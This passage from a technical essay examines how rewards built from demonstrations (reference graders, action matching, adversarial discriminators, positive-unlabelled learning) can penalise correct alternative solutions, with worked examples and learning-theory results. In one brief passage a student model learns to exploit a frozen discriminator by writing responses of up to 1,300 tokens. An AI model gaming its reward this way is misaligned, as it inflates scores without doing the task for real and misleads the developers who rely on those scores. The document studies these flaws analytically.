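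Several designs try to use a reference solution without requiring every solution to follow it. In *QED-Nano* (2026), a paper on training a small model to prove theorems, the grader is prompted to match the steps of a different valid method to points in the marking scheme that play the same logical role. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) marks each solution with both a fixed checklist and a more flexible scheme, then keeps the higher mark. This agreed better with human marks, although the grader sometimes still penalised untidy or unusual presentation in solutions it had correctly identified as valid.

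*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) collects several reference solutions per problem and groups similar ones together. Its grader marks each solution against the group closest to it. It would mark a proof like Trace B using a scheme about squares, provided someone had already posted such a proof.

On a set of competition proofs from the MathArena website, a similar reference reduced the average error from 2.32 to 2.27 points out of seven. Building a marking scheme from that reference reduced the error to 1.49. The best version, with an error of 1.26, gave points for reaching the same intermediate results as the reference or equivalent ones. This leaves some freedom in how a proof gets from one result to the next, but a proof that avoids those results altogether could still lose marks.

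Removing the reference would not solve the problem, because graders also make the opposite mistake of marking flawed proofs too generously. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) found this to be the main failure in its tests. In one case, a grader gave a flawed proof full marks in all 16 attempts, while the human mark was 5 out of 7, so averaging the attempts would not have corrected the error.

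### Matching an agent's actions

Developers use the same kind of comparison for *agents*, models that act on a computer by clicking, typing or calling other programs. The demonstration is a log of a person's or model's actions, and the reward depends on whether the policy's next action matches the logged one.

A person can save a document by clicking an icon, opening a menu or pressing a keyboard shortcut. If the logged solution uses the menu, a rule that only rewards matching the log gives no credit to the other two. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises existing evaluation methods for relying mainly on one reference path and so penalising legitimate strategies.

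*GUI-Libra* (2026) uses a simple case to explain why a matching score can also mislead about progress. An agent can choose the logged action, another valid action or an invalid one, and the score counts only the logged action. One agent chooses the logged action half the time and the other valid action half the time, so it never makes a mistake but scores 50%. A second agent chooses the logged action 60% of the time and the invalid one 40% of the time, so it scores 60%. Over ten such steps, if any invalid action ruins the task, the first agent always succeeds and the second succeeds about 0.6% of the time.

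This example shows that matching can rank agents wrongly, but not how often it does. It is hard to find good counts of the valid action sequences that matching rejects, so the size of the problem for real agents is uncertain.

The rule for deciding whether two actions match can introduce further errors. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) trains agents with a rule that accepts a click only if it is within 5% of the screen's width and height from the logged click, so a click on another valid button gets no credit. The rule also treats all text entries as matching, so an agent that types the wrong destination into a travel website gets full credit.

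Text similarity can score two actions as almost identical when they do completely different things. *RMSWeb* (2026) gives the example of clicks on items 18 and 19 of a page, and notes that "100" and "1000" also look alike. The same weakness gave Trace C its high score. Exact matching, by contrast, rejects text that differs only in formatting. The reward in *RMSWeb* therefore first checks that the actions are of the same type, then compares the details that matter for the task. This prevents many false matches, but a valid action of a different type still loses credit.

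Another approach is to record more than one valid action. *OpenCUA* (2025) includes a test of 100 computer tasks for which people listed several valid actions at each step. *LiteGUI* (2026) uses human-verified sets of valid actions to guide the policy and to calculate its reward. These lists reduce the penalty for the alternatives that people thought of, but they take work to write, and an agent may still find a valid action that isn't listed.

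*ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, combines several people's recordings of each task into a graph, with screens as points and actions as the links between them. An agent can start along one person's route and finish along another's, as long as it reaches the final screen. The graph still contains only the screens and actions that someone recorded.

A more general method is to ignore the actions and check their result. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes this method in τ-Bench, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated user and calls programs on the user's behalf. The test runs a correct sequence of actions to find the correct final state, and any other sequence that leads to an equivalent state also passes. For example, an agent might look up a customer's purchase before or after reading the refund policy, and it passes either way if the right refund is in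 the database at the end.

*A Matter of TASTE* notes that checking only the end state misses how efficiently the agent worked and how well it dealt with the user. Such a check also reveals little when the task is to find information, since an agent that looks up the right record and one that does nothing may leave the database in the same state.

*EnvFactory* (2026) therefore combines the two kinds of evidence. Leaving out a deduction for excessive length, its reward is

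$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}},$$

where $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's calls match the reference sequence, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the final state is right, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

A larger $\alpha$ penalises a correct run more for taking a different route. Suppose a correct run scores 0.30 for its sequence and 1 for its final state, while a wrong run that closely copies the reference scores 0.91 and 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the correct run gets 0.65 and the wrong one gets about 0.46. If $\alpha$ is above about 0.62, the wrong run scores higher.

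## Rewards learned by telling expert solutions from the model's own

A formula that compares two texts treats all differences alike, so it can't distinguish a new method from a mistake. A learned reward might do better, because training can teach it which differences matter. Most such rewards are based on a *discriminator*, a classifier that estimates the probability that a solution came from an expert and not from the policy.

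The reward for Trace B, the correct solution by another method, depends on what the discriminator learns. The easiest case to analyse is a discriminator that perfectly tells expert solutions from the model's own, and such a discriminator penalises Trace B.

### What a perfect discriminator measures

During training, the discriminator sees equal numbers of expert solutions and policy solutions. For one particular solution $y$, let $p_E(y)$ be the probability that an expert writes it and $p_\pi(y)$ the probability that the policy does. The discriminator's output $D(y)$ lies between 0 and 1. The standard training objective favours high outputs on expert solutions and low outputs on the policy's, and $y$ contributes

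$$p_E(y)\log D(y) + p_\pi(y)\log\bigl(1-D(y)\bigr).$$

This is largest where its derivative with respect to $D(y)$ is zero, which means that $p_E(y)/D(y) = p_\pi(y)/(1-D(y))$. Solving for the output gives

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_E(y)}{p_E(y)+p_\pi(y)}.$$

For example, a solution that experts write twice as often as the policy gets an output of 2/3. Fanconi and colleagues turn the output into a reward by taking its log-odds, which they do token by token. For a whole solution, the result is

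$$R(y) = \log D^*(y) - \log\bigl(1-D^*(y)\bigr) = \log\frac{p_E(y)}{p_\pi(y)}.$$

The reward is positive if experts write the solution more often than the policy does, and negative if they write it less often. It depends only on these two frequencies, so a correct solution and a wrong one with the same frequencies get the same reward.

### The numbers for the four traces

In the earlier example of summing the first ten odd numbers, each trace now stands for all solutions of its type. Suppose the policy pairs the numbers correctly (Trace A) 50% of the time, uses the rule about squares (Trace B) 30% of the time, and pairs the numbers but gets the sums wrong (Trace C) 20% of the time. The table gives the rewards under three assumptions about the experts.

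| Trace | Share of policy's solutions | Experts always use A | 5% of experts use B | 5% use B and 5% make C's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| B (correct, other method) | 30% | −∞ | −1.79 | −1.79 |
| C (wrong copy) | 20% | −∞ | −∞ | −1.39 |

If experts always use A, it earns a reward of $\log(1/0.5)$, or $\log 2$, while B and C both earn minus infinity. A appears among both the experts' solutions and the policy's, but B and C appear only among the policy's. The discriminator can therefore reject both with certainty, and its training gives it no incentive to distinguish between them.

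If 5% of experts use B, it earns $\log(0.05/0.30)$, or about −1.79. This is better than minus infinity but still much less than A earns, even though B is fully correct. In the last column, where 5% of experts also make C's mistake, C scores higher than B only because the policy writes C less often.

No program can train on a reward of minus infinity, so developers set a minimum reward. Suppose the minimum is −5, the experts always use A, and a group of ten solutions matches the policy's usual proportions. GRPO then gives A an advantage of +1 and gives B and C −1 each, so training suppresses B, the correct alternative, as strongly as C, the wrong copy. If 5% of experts use B, the advantages are +0.86 for A, −0.27 for B and −1.75 for C, so training still makes B less likely, but less strongly.

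The choice of floor can erase a difference between two solutions' rewards. If the developer limits rewards to between −1 and 1, B's −1.79 becomes −1, the same as C's, and B no longer gains anything from the 5% of experts who use it. Fanconi and colleagues tried six settings for the limit on their token rewards, including no limit, and accuracy varied only between 52% and 58% with no clear pattern. But accuracy alone wouldn't show whether a limit had erased a difference like the one between B and C.

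Other formulas change the spacing of the rewards but not their order. For example, some methods use $-\log(1-D)$, which would give A a reward of 1.10 and both B and C a reward of 0 if experts always use A.

### A reward that depends on the policy

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a discriminator's reward depends explicitly on which policy solutions serve as its negative examples. For example, if 5% of experts use the rule about squares, the reward for Trace B is −1.79 when the policy writes the rule 30% of the time, 0 at 5%, and +1.61 at 1%, even though the mathematics in Trace B stays the same.

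Under ideal conditions, the penalty on a method that experts use therefore lasts only until the policy uses it as often as they do. The policy's average reward is minus its KL divergence from the experts (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), so it is highest when the two match. If no expert uses a method, the penalty lasts until the policy stops using it.

The self-correction also needs up-to-date negative examples. To keep training stable, Fanconi and colleagues train the discriminator on policy solutions sampled from the 50 most recent batches. Suppose 5% of experts use B, and B makes up 20% of the policy solutions in those batches but only 5% of those the policy now writes. B's reward should be 0, but it is $\log(0.05/0.20)$, or −1.39, so training pushes B's share below the experts' rate. The share can recover as newer solutions replace the old ones, if the policy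 still writes B often enough for training to reward it.

### Adversarial distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chat models. The expert, or *teacher*, is OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and they can see only its text, not its internal probabilities. The policy is a smaller model called the *student*. They collected the teacher's responses to 200,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For one pass through this data, they train the student to imitate the teacher's responses and the discriminator to tell the two models' responses apart. The student then writes eight responses to each prompt and is trained on the discriminator's scores with GRPO, while the discriminator continues to train on the student's new responses.

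Their discriminator gives each response a score $S(y)$ of any size and learns from pairs. For a teacher response $y_T$ and a student response $y_S$ to the same prompt, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(S(y_T) - S(y_S)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the teacher's score rises above the student's.

This may look like a judgement of quality, but a perfect discriminator would again learn only relative frequency. Consider two responses, $a$ and $b$. The pair in which the teacher wrote $a$ and the student $b$ occurs with probability $p_E(a)\,p_\pi(b)$, and the reverse pair with probability $p_E(b)\,p_\pi(a)$. The loss is lowest when the difference between the scores equals the log of the ratio of these two probabilities:

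$$S(a) - S(b) = \log\frac{p_E(a)}{p_\pi(a)} - \log\frac{p_E(b)}{p_\pi(b)}.$$

The score is therefore the earlier reward plus a constant for each prompt, and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean.

The discriminator learns to score the student's response below the teacher's even when the student's is clearer or more accurate, because the pairs don't reflect which response is better. This can easily happen late in training. When GPT-4o graded responses to test prompts from the same source, the largest student averaged 52.1 and the teacher 51.7.

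Even so, the method worked. The same model scored 50.0 before training and 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. Human judges also preferred the new method's responses more than half the time in almost every comparison. But these are open-ended chat prompts, and a grader's overall impression of a response gives little evidence of whether correct solutions that used other approaches lost reward.

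The trained student also shows that real discriminators are far from ideal. Its responses to the test prompts averaged 439 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329. A perfect discriminator would have detected this difference, and full training against that discriminator would have removed it.

The result for Trace B assumes that the discriminator has enough data to estimate how often experts use each method, that it can represent any distinction between solutions, and that every policy solution counts as a negative example. Real systems can depart from each assumption, with different consequences.

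### When demonstrations are few

Ye and colleagues use one teacher response per prompt, which is typical of demonstration datasets. If 5% of experts would use the rule about squares, there is a 95% chance that a single demonstration doesn't use it, and an 81% chance that none of four do. A developer would need 59 demonstrations of the same problem to have a 95% chance of seeing the rule at least once. So for most problems, a developer can't tell from the demonstrations whether a minority of experts use a method or none do.

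A discriminator can partly make up for this by learning from many problems at once. Suppose there are 1,000 problems with one demonstration each, and the expert uses a general rule instead of working through the numbers in about 50 of them. A discriminator that recognises this as a type of solution could learn that experts sometimes write it, and would give Trace B a reward of about −1.8, whereas one that treats each problem separately would give it the minimum reward.

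Scarce data can also cause the discriminator to memorise its training examples. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) studied this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object. Xu and Denil used 50 successful attempts as expert data and held out other expert attempts for testing. As the policy improved, a standard discriminator kept recognising the attempts it had trained on but became less likely to recognise the held-out attempts as successes.

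They suggest that once the policy behaves much like the expert, the discriminator can tell the two apart only by irrelevant details, such as features of the surroundings. The equivalent in a language model would be a reward that rejects even a new expert's solution by the usual method. The lost reward would then have little to do with the choice of method, and a developer who measured only the scores of unusual solutions could mistake this general failure for a divergence penalty.

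### What a limited discriminator picks up

A discriminator is a neural network with finite training, so it can't make every possible distinction and has to rely on features that many solutions share. If the policy makes many mistakes and the experts make few, sound steps are a useful sign of an expert solution. A discriminator that relied on soundness would give Trace B a high score even though no expert had used its method.

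Fanconi and colleagues give some evidence that a learned reward can respond to soundness. They took correct solutions to arithmetic word problems, changed one number or operator in each, and found where the reward fell most sharply. With rewards trained on every token, that point was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 32% by chance. However, the discriminator's training had included similar corruptions, so the test mainly shows that the discriminator learned to detect those. The test did not measure how the reward scores a sound method absent from its training.

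Style is an equally useful sign of who wrote a solution, and is often easier to learn. An expert may write short sentences, define every symbol, or always end the same way. A discriminator that relied on such habits would give Trace C a high score because C copies the expert's sentences. It would penalise Trace B only for differences in style, so the same method could score well or badly depending on how the policy wrote it up.

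Ye and colleagues found that their student shared fewer short phrases with the teacher than a student trained by supervised fine-tuning, yet received better grades. They conclude that it had picked up the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics" rather than its exact wording. A developer may want that from a chat assistant, but for a mathematical solution, it is unclear whether the student has learned to reason better or only to present its work the way the teacher does.

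A larger discriminator may not help. When Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator instead of a 3-billion-parameter one, the student's grade fell from 48.9 to 47.8. A 7-billion-parameter student lost 0.3 points when its discriminator doubled in size. The researchers attribute both drops to an imbalance between student and discriminator. The results also fit the idea that a more powerful discriminator finds more irrelevant differences between the expert's solutions and the student's, but they don't establish which explanation is right.

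Treating all of a weak policy's solutions as negative examples does little harm early in training, when most of them are wrong. A developer might therefore train the discriminator at that stage and freeze it before correct alternatives become common among the negatives. However, when Ye and colleagues tried a frozen discriminator, the student had learned to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. The discriminator that kept training showed no such problem over thousands of steps, but continued training also adds each new batch of correct policy solutions to the negative examples.

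### Treating the policy's solutions as unlabelled

Xu and Denil propose treating the policy's solutions as unlabelled rather than as failures, because some of them are correct. Expert solutions still count as successes. Learning from a set of known successes and a set of unlabelled examples is called *positive-unlabelled learning*.

The method needs an estimate of $\eta$, the share of the policy's solutions that are good. If we knew which solutions were bad, we could train the discriminator to give high outputs to expert solutions and low outputs to the bad ones. We don't know that, but we can estimate the loss on the bad ones by subtraction. The policy's average loss combines a share $\eta$ from good solutions and a share $1-\eta$ from bad ones. If the good ones resemble expert solutions, then subtracting $\eta$ times the experts' average loss leaves only the part from the bad ones. Writing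 $\mathbb{E}_E$ and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for averages over the experts' and the policy's solutions, the corrected loss is

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log D] \;+\; \max\Bigl(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log(1-D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[-\log(1-D)]\Bigr).$$

The second part estimates the loss on bad solutions. The true loss can't be negative, but an estimate from limited data can be, and a flexible network would lower its training loss by making the estimate negative. The maximum prevents the estimate from falling below $-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small allowance for noise.

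In the lifting task, the correction prevented the memorisation described above. The corrected discriminator classified all held-out expert attempts as successes throughout training and still recognised failures. The policy trained with it came close to the expert's performance. The corrected method also clearly beat the standard one at stacking blocks.

The correction doesn't help Trace B if experts always use A. Suppose the developer sets $\eta$ to 0.5. A perfect discriminator would then output $\eta\,p_E(y)/p_\pi(y)$, which is $0.5 \times 1/0.5 = 1$ for A but still 0 for both B and C. The subtraction removes good solutions from the bad set only if they resemble the experts', so B stays in that set.

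In this example, 80% of the policy's solutions are correct. If the developer sets $\eta$ to this true value, the subtraction assumes that 80% of the policy's solutions look like A, when only 50% do. The estimate can then fall to its lower limit, where the loss no longer determines the outputs for B and C. The discriminator might accept B because its steps are sound, or C because it reads like A. Xu and Denil acknowledge this in general terms, writing that the objective encourages the discriminator to accept some proportion of the unlabelled examples but leaves the choice of which ones to its inductive bias (its built-in tendency to treat certain inputs as alike).

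Their experiments don't test this choice directly. The discriminator generalised from some of the expert's attempts to held-out ones, but this doesn't show that it would accept a quite different way of lifting the object.

$\eta$ is also hard to estimate. In the lifting task, the discriminator classified everything as failure when $\eta$ was low and as success when it was high, and 0.5 gave the best results. Xu and Denil note that $\eta$ should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed and choose it by trial and error. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also uses 0.5 throughout.

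A single value suits language models even less, because the share of correct solutions varies between problems. A policy might be right 95% of the time on one problem and 5% of the time on another. With a value of 0.5 for both, the discriminator would reject many correct solutions to the first problem and accept many incorrect solutions to the second. Experts could estimate the share better by grading a random sample of solutions, but they would have to repeat the work as the policy improved.

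### Sorting the policy's solutions before training

Developers of reasoning models have mostly changed the labels. The first version of Fanconi and colleagues' method, from October 2025, still labelled every policy solution negative, but added corrupted expert solutions to the negatives. For arithmetic, a corruption might change a plus sign to a minus, alter a number slightly, or swap the final answer with an earlier result.

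These corruptions are essentially copies of Trace C. A good solution and a bad one now share almost all their words, so the discriminator has to use more than the expert's phrasing to tell them apart. But the corruptions don't help Trace B, which still appears only among the negatives. Fanconi and colleagues later concluded that separating solutions by author encourages the discriminator to rely on style more than reasoning. In one of their tests, a reward trained this way correlated only 0.18 with correctness. The current version counts policy solutions that reach the expert's answer as positive examples.

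Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, make a similar change with the help of a checker. Their theory starts from the same kind of discriminator but extracts the reward differently. They write the discriminator's output as

$$D(y) = \frac{\tilde p(y)}{\tilde p(y) + p_\pi(y)}, \qquad \tilde p(y) \propto e^{r(y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward. For a perfect discriminator, $\tilde p$ has to equal $p_E$, so the reward is $\log p_E(y)$ plus a constant. It no longer depends on how often the policy writes a solution, which removes the odd case where the wrong Trace C beat the correct Trace B only because the policy wrote it less often. However, it still depends on how often experts write a solution. If 95% of experts use A and 5% use B, then B's reward is $\log 19$, or about 2.9, below A's, whatever the policy does.

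In practice, Wu and colleagues found this kind of training unstable. They therefore moved the policy's correct solutions into the expert data and kept only its failed ones as negatives. In the odd-number example, B would join A among the positives and only C would remain negative. A perfect discriminator could then give A and B the same high score, and the divergence penalty would disappear. (Trace D, the lucky guess, would also count as positive if the checker looked only at the answer.)

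Wu and colleagues trained two small models on mathematics and then on programming, using four demonstrations per problem from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The policy's reward combined the checker's result (weight 1) with the learned reward (weight 0.05 or 0.1). The table compares this method with training on the checker's result alone and with copying the demonstrations. It gives average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems.

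| Training | Smaller model, maths (%) | Smaller model, code (%) | Larger model, maths (%) | Larger model, code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Copying demonstrations | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Checker only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Checker and learned reward | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

The learned reward improved results by 1.8 to 4.3 points over training with the checker alone. Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller model without the checker's verdict in its reward, and report that it improved by 13.6% over the untrained model on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The checker presumably still sorted the solutions for the discriminator, so this doesn't test learning without a checker.

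They report that moving correct solutions to the positive side made training much more stable and improved the final results. This supports the view that counting correct solutions as negatives is harmful. It doesn't show how much of the harm came from penalising different methods, because the change also stopped correct solutions that used the expert's method from being counted as negatives. The change also requires a reliable checker.

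None of the results above separately measures the reward for correct solutions that use a method absent from the demonstrations. Accuracy, grades and correlations all combine these solutions with the far more common ones that use familiar methods. A direct test could use problems whose solutions people have already sorted by strategy, such as Yang and colleagues' 80 competition problems. A researcher could train a discriminator on demonstrations of one strategy per problem, then compare its scores for new correct solutions that use that strategy, correct solutions that use other strategies, and copies of the demonstrations that contain errors. The same model should write all the test solutions in the same style, so that differences in phrasing couldn't explain differences in scores.

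## What correct examples can teach about solutions nobody demonstrated

If no expert has used the rule about squares, a near-perfect discriminator gives Trace B a very low reward, even though it is correct. A better discriminator would help only if the demonstrations contained some evidence that B is correct. Otherwise, the developer needs another source of evidence.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. In its setting, a question can have many correct answers, and the learner sees one of them for each training question. The paper shows that a learner can do well on new questions without finding out which other answers are correct.

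### Matching the expert's value

An answer here is a complete text, including any working, and it is correct if it would get full marks. For a question $x$, let $r_\star(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ is correct and 0 if not. The set of correct answers is then

$$\sigma_\star(x) = \{\,y : r_\star(x,y) = 1\,\}.$$

This set can be enormous, because it contains every acceptable wording of every sound method. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is its average reward,

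$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[r_\star(x,y)\bigr],$$

which in this case is just its accuracy. The aim is a policy whose value is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ below the expert's.

Many policies can meet this aim. Suppose experts solve the odd-number problem by pairing 95% of the time and with the rule about squares 5% of the time. A policy that always pairs and a policy that always uses squares both have a value of 1, the same as the experts. Matching the experts' *distribution* is a stricter goal, since it requires the same 95-to-5 mixture. A perfect discriminator's reward, the density ratio, pushes the policy towards this mixture.

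Matching an expert's choices can be impossible even when answering correctly is trivial. Suppose there are 200 equally likely questions with two possible answers each, and both answers are always correct. Any policy then has a value of 1 without training. Suppose also that an expert has a fixed but arbitrary favourite answer to each question. After 100 demonstrations, at least 100 questions remain unseen, and the demonstrations give no information about the expert's favourites on those questions. Whatever probabilities the policy assigns on an unseen question, its distance from the expert is 1/2 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance over all 200 questions is therefore at least 1/4.

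Any guarantee about unseen questions requires assuming some regularity. One option is to assume that the expert is simple, meaning that the expert's policy belongs to a limited list $\Pi$ of candidates. Supervised fine-tuning then works well, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows with $\log|\Pi|$. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule of correctness is simple, meaning that the true rule $r_\star$ belongs to a limited list $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates. The expert can then choose among the correct answers in any way. They argue that this is more realistic, because it is easier to describe what makes a solution correct than how particular students write.

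When the expert is always right, assuming a short list of possible rules for correct answers is also weaker than assuming a short list of possible experts. For any candidate expert, we can write a rule that accepts exactly the answers that expert might give, so a short list of experts yields an equally short list of rules. But a short list of rules doesn't yield a short list of experts, because even one rule that accepts two answers is compatible with infinitely many experts, who could give the first answer with any probability from 0 to 1.

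### Two rules that fit the same examples

Joshi and colleagues' smallest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. The strict rule accepts only 0 on every question, while the lenient rule accepts both. Every demonstration shows 0.

Both rules fit the data, however many demonstrations there are. If the lenient rule is true, the expert just prefers 0. So we can't tell from the demonstrations whether 1 is correct.

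Suppose a developer looks for the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, among all policies that stay within one of the two rules. The best policy always answers 0 on the questions in the data. Its answers to other questions don't affect the likelihood, so a policy that answers 1 on all of those scores as well as one that answers 0. With 100 demonstrations and 10,000 equally likely questions, such a policy could answer 1 on at least 9,900 questions. If the strict rule is true, this policy's value is at most 1%, while the expert's is 100%.

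This is a worst case, and a real network would almost certainly avoid it. After training on 100 examples of the answer 0, it would answer 0 to the next question because it uses the same parameters for every question. But that success would come from how the network generalises, since the likelihood of the training examples is the same whichever of the two answers it gives.

Joshi and colleagues show that allowing only one policy per rule, say the policy that chooses evenly among the accepted answers, can break the tie in favour of the wrong rule. Suppose there is one question, and the expert always gives the same answer, $y^\star$. The first rule accepts $y^\star$ and nine other answers. The second, which is the true one, accepts $y^\star$ and ten answers that the first rejects. The first rule's policy gives $y^\star$ a probability of 1/10, and the second's gives it 1/11. Each demonstration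 is therefore 1.1 times as likely under the first rule as under the second, and 100 demonstrations are about 14,000 times as likely.

The developer becomes very confident in the wrong rule and ends up with a policy that is right only 10% of the time, although a policy that always wrote $y^\star$ would always be right. This happens because the developer wrongly assumed that an expert has no preferences among correct answers.

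The same kind of assumption determines whether a method's absence from the demonstrations is evidence against it. Suppose the developer knows that 5% of experts would use the rule about squares if it were valid. Its absence from one demonstration is then almost no evidence against it, but its absence from 59 independent demonstrations of the same problem is substantial evidence. If experts might avoid the rule out of habit or because of how they were taught, its absence from even 59 demonstrations could be very weak evidence.

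### What every surviving rule accepts

The same reasoning applies to the four solutions to the odd-number problem. Suppose a developer is considering four rules for what counts as correct, and the only demonstration is Trace A.

| Rule | A (expert's) | B (squares) | C (wrong copy) | D (lucky guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sound working by pairing | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 2. Sound working by any method | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
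| 3. Correct final answer | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 4. The layout of A | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |

All four rules accept A, so the demonstration eliminates none of them. But a policy that writes A is correct whichever rule is true, and A is the only trace for which this holds. Joshi and colleagues use the name *common intersection* for the strategy of writing an answer that every remaining rule accepts, if there is one.

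This result gives limited support to each side of the argument about imitation rewards. The demonstration doesn't justify scoring B as low as C, which treats B as wrong, but critics can't use it to show that B deserves full marks. It does justify writing A as the cautious choice. However, a policy only has to produce one good answer, while a reward has to score every answer the policy produces, so a good reason to write A isn't a good reason to penalise B. A policy that only writes A also loses its other methods, and researchers have measured this loss in trained models.

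Outside knowledge can eliminate rules without any new demonstrations. A developer who knows some mathematics would delete rules 1 and 4, since a solution's correctness doesn't depend on using pairs or on its layout. Both remaining rules accept B, so B becomes as safe as A even though no expert has written it.

Demonstrations on other problems can have the same effect. Suppose the four rules apply to a collection of problems, and the expert solves another one by induction. That solution contradicts rules 1 and 4. The remaining rules, 2 and 3, both accept B on the odd-number problem. So correct examples can show that an undemonstrated solution is correct, but only if the candidate rules connect one problem to another.

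Rules 2 and 3 disagree about D, the lucky guess, but both accept any sound solution with a correct answer. The expert writes only solutions of that kind, so no number of demonstrations can show whether a correct answer is enough by itself.

The cautious strategy also can't always prevent mistakes. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) prove that a learner can be sure of making no mistakes only if every question has at least one answer that all the candidate rules accept. If a question has no such answer, the learner has to risk one that at least one rule rejects.

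### Learning without feedback on mistakes

For these cases, Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm that answers questions one at a time. After each answer, it receives the expert's correct answer but no feedback on whether its own was right. An answer that differs from the expert's may be a mistake or another correct solution.

Voting is an obvious approach, but it can go wrong. The algorithm gives the answer that the most surviving rules accept, then deletes any rule that rejects the expert's answer. Suppose a developer has three problems and two methods, pairing (P) and a formula (F), and is unsure which method is valid for which problem. The table lists the methods that each of four rules accepts.

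| Rule | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P |
| 2 | P or F | P | P |
| 3 | P or F | P or F | P |
| 4 (true) | F | F | F |

Suppose the expert always uses F and ties go to P. On problem 1, three rules accept P and three accept F, so the vote is wrong, and the expert's solution then eliminates only rule 1. On problem 2, two rules accept P and two accept F, so the vote is wrong again, and the expert's solution eliminates only rule 2. On problem 3, the last two rules tie, and the vote is wrong a third time.

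In general, voting can make up to $|\mathcal{R}| - 1$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of rules. Joshi and colleagues construct classes where it makes nearly half that many, or 499,999 mistakes with a million rules.

Their better algorithm gives each rule a weight, starting at 1, and chooses the answer with the largest total weight of rules accepting it. After seeing the expert's answer, it updates each rule's weight as follows:

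- If the rule rejects the expert's answer, its weight becomes 0.
- If the rule accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.
- If the rule accepts the expert's answer but rejects the algorithm's, its weight doubles.

The doubling is new. It gives such a rule more influence next time, because the rule might be the true one, in which case the algorithm has just made a mistake.

Here is how the weights change on the same three problems, again with ties going to P.

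| Problem | Weight for P | Weight for F | Algorithm's choice | Weights of rules 1 to 4 afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | P (wrong) | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | F (right) | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | F (right) | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 |

After the first problem, rule 4 has twice the weight of each of the other remaining rules. This extra weight breaks the next two ties in favour of F, so the algorithm makes one mistake instead of three.

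### Why the number of mistakes stays small

Joshi and colleagues prove that this algorithm makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. The proof compares the total weight of all the rules with the weight of the true rule.

First, the total weight never increases. For a given question, divide the rules that matter into three groups. Let $a$ be the total weight of the rules that accept only the expert's answer, $b$ the weight of those that accept both answers, and $c$ the weight of those that accept only the algorithm's. The algorithm chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so

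$$b + c \ge a + b, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad c \ge a.$$

The update doubles the first group, which adds $a$ to the total, and deletes the third, which removes $c$. It also deletes any rules that reject both answers. The total therefore never rises. On problem 1 in the example, rule 4 gains 1 and rule 1 loses 1, so the total stays at 4.

Second, the true rule accepts every answer the expert gives, so its weight never falls, and it doubles each time the algorithm makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$. No single rule can weigh more than the total, which started at $|\mathcal{R}|$, so

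$$2^M \le |\mathcal{R}|, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M \le \log_2|\mathcal{R}|.$$

For four rules the limit is two mistakes, and for a million rules it is 19.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of correct answers per question, so a problem with millions of acceptable solutions is no harder than one with two. The algorithm also follows the cautious strategy automatically. An answer that every surviving rule accepts has the largest possible weight, so whenever such an answer exists, the algorithm gives one.

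Usually, an algorithm is trained on a fixed file of demonstrations and then given new questions. For this case, Joshi and colleagues run the algorithm once through the file and save its state before each demonstration. They then answer each new question with a saved state picked at random. If, with a million rules, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes on 1,000 random training questions, the average error rate of the saved states is at most about 2%. The number of demonstrations needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore grows in proportion to $\log|\mathcal{R}|/\varepsilon$.

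### The distance to a real model

The theorem assumes that the true rule is on the list, which is hard to ensure in practice. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a list could consist of every parameter setting of a neural network that scores answers. With 32 bits per parameter, $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ is at most 32 times the number of parameters. A scoring network with 7 billion parameters would give a limit of 224 billion mistakes, which is too high to be a useful guarantee for a collection like the 200,000 prompts in Ye and colleagues' chat experiment. A small network would give a lower limit, but its settings are less likely to include a correct rule for judging mathematical proofs.

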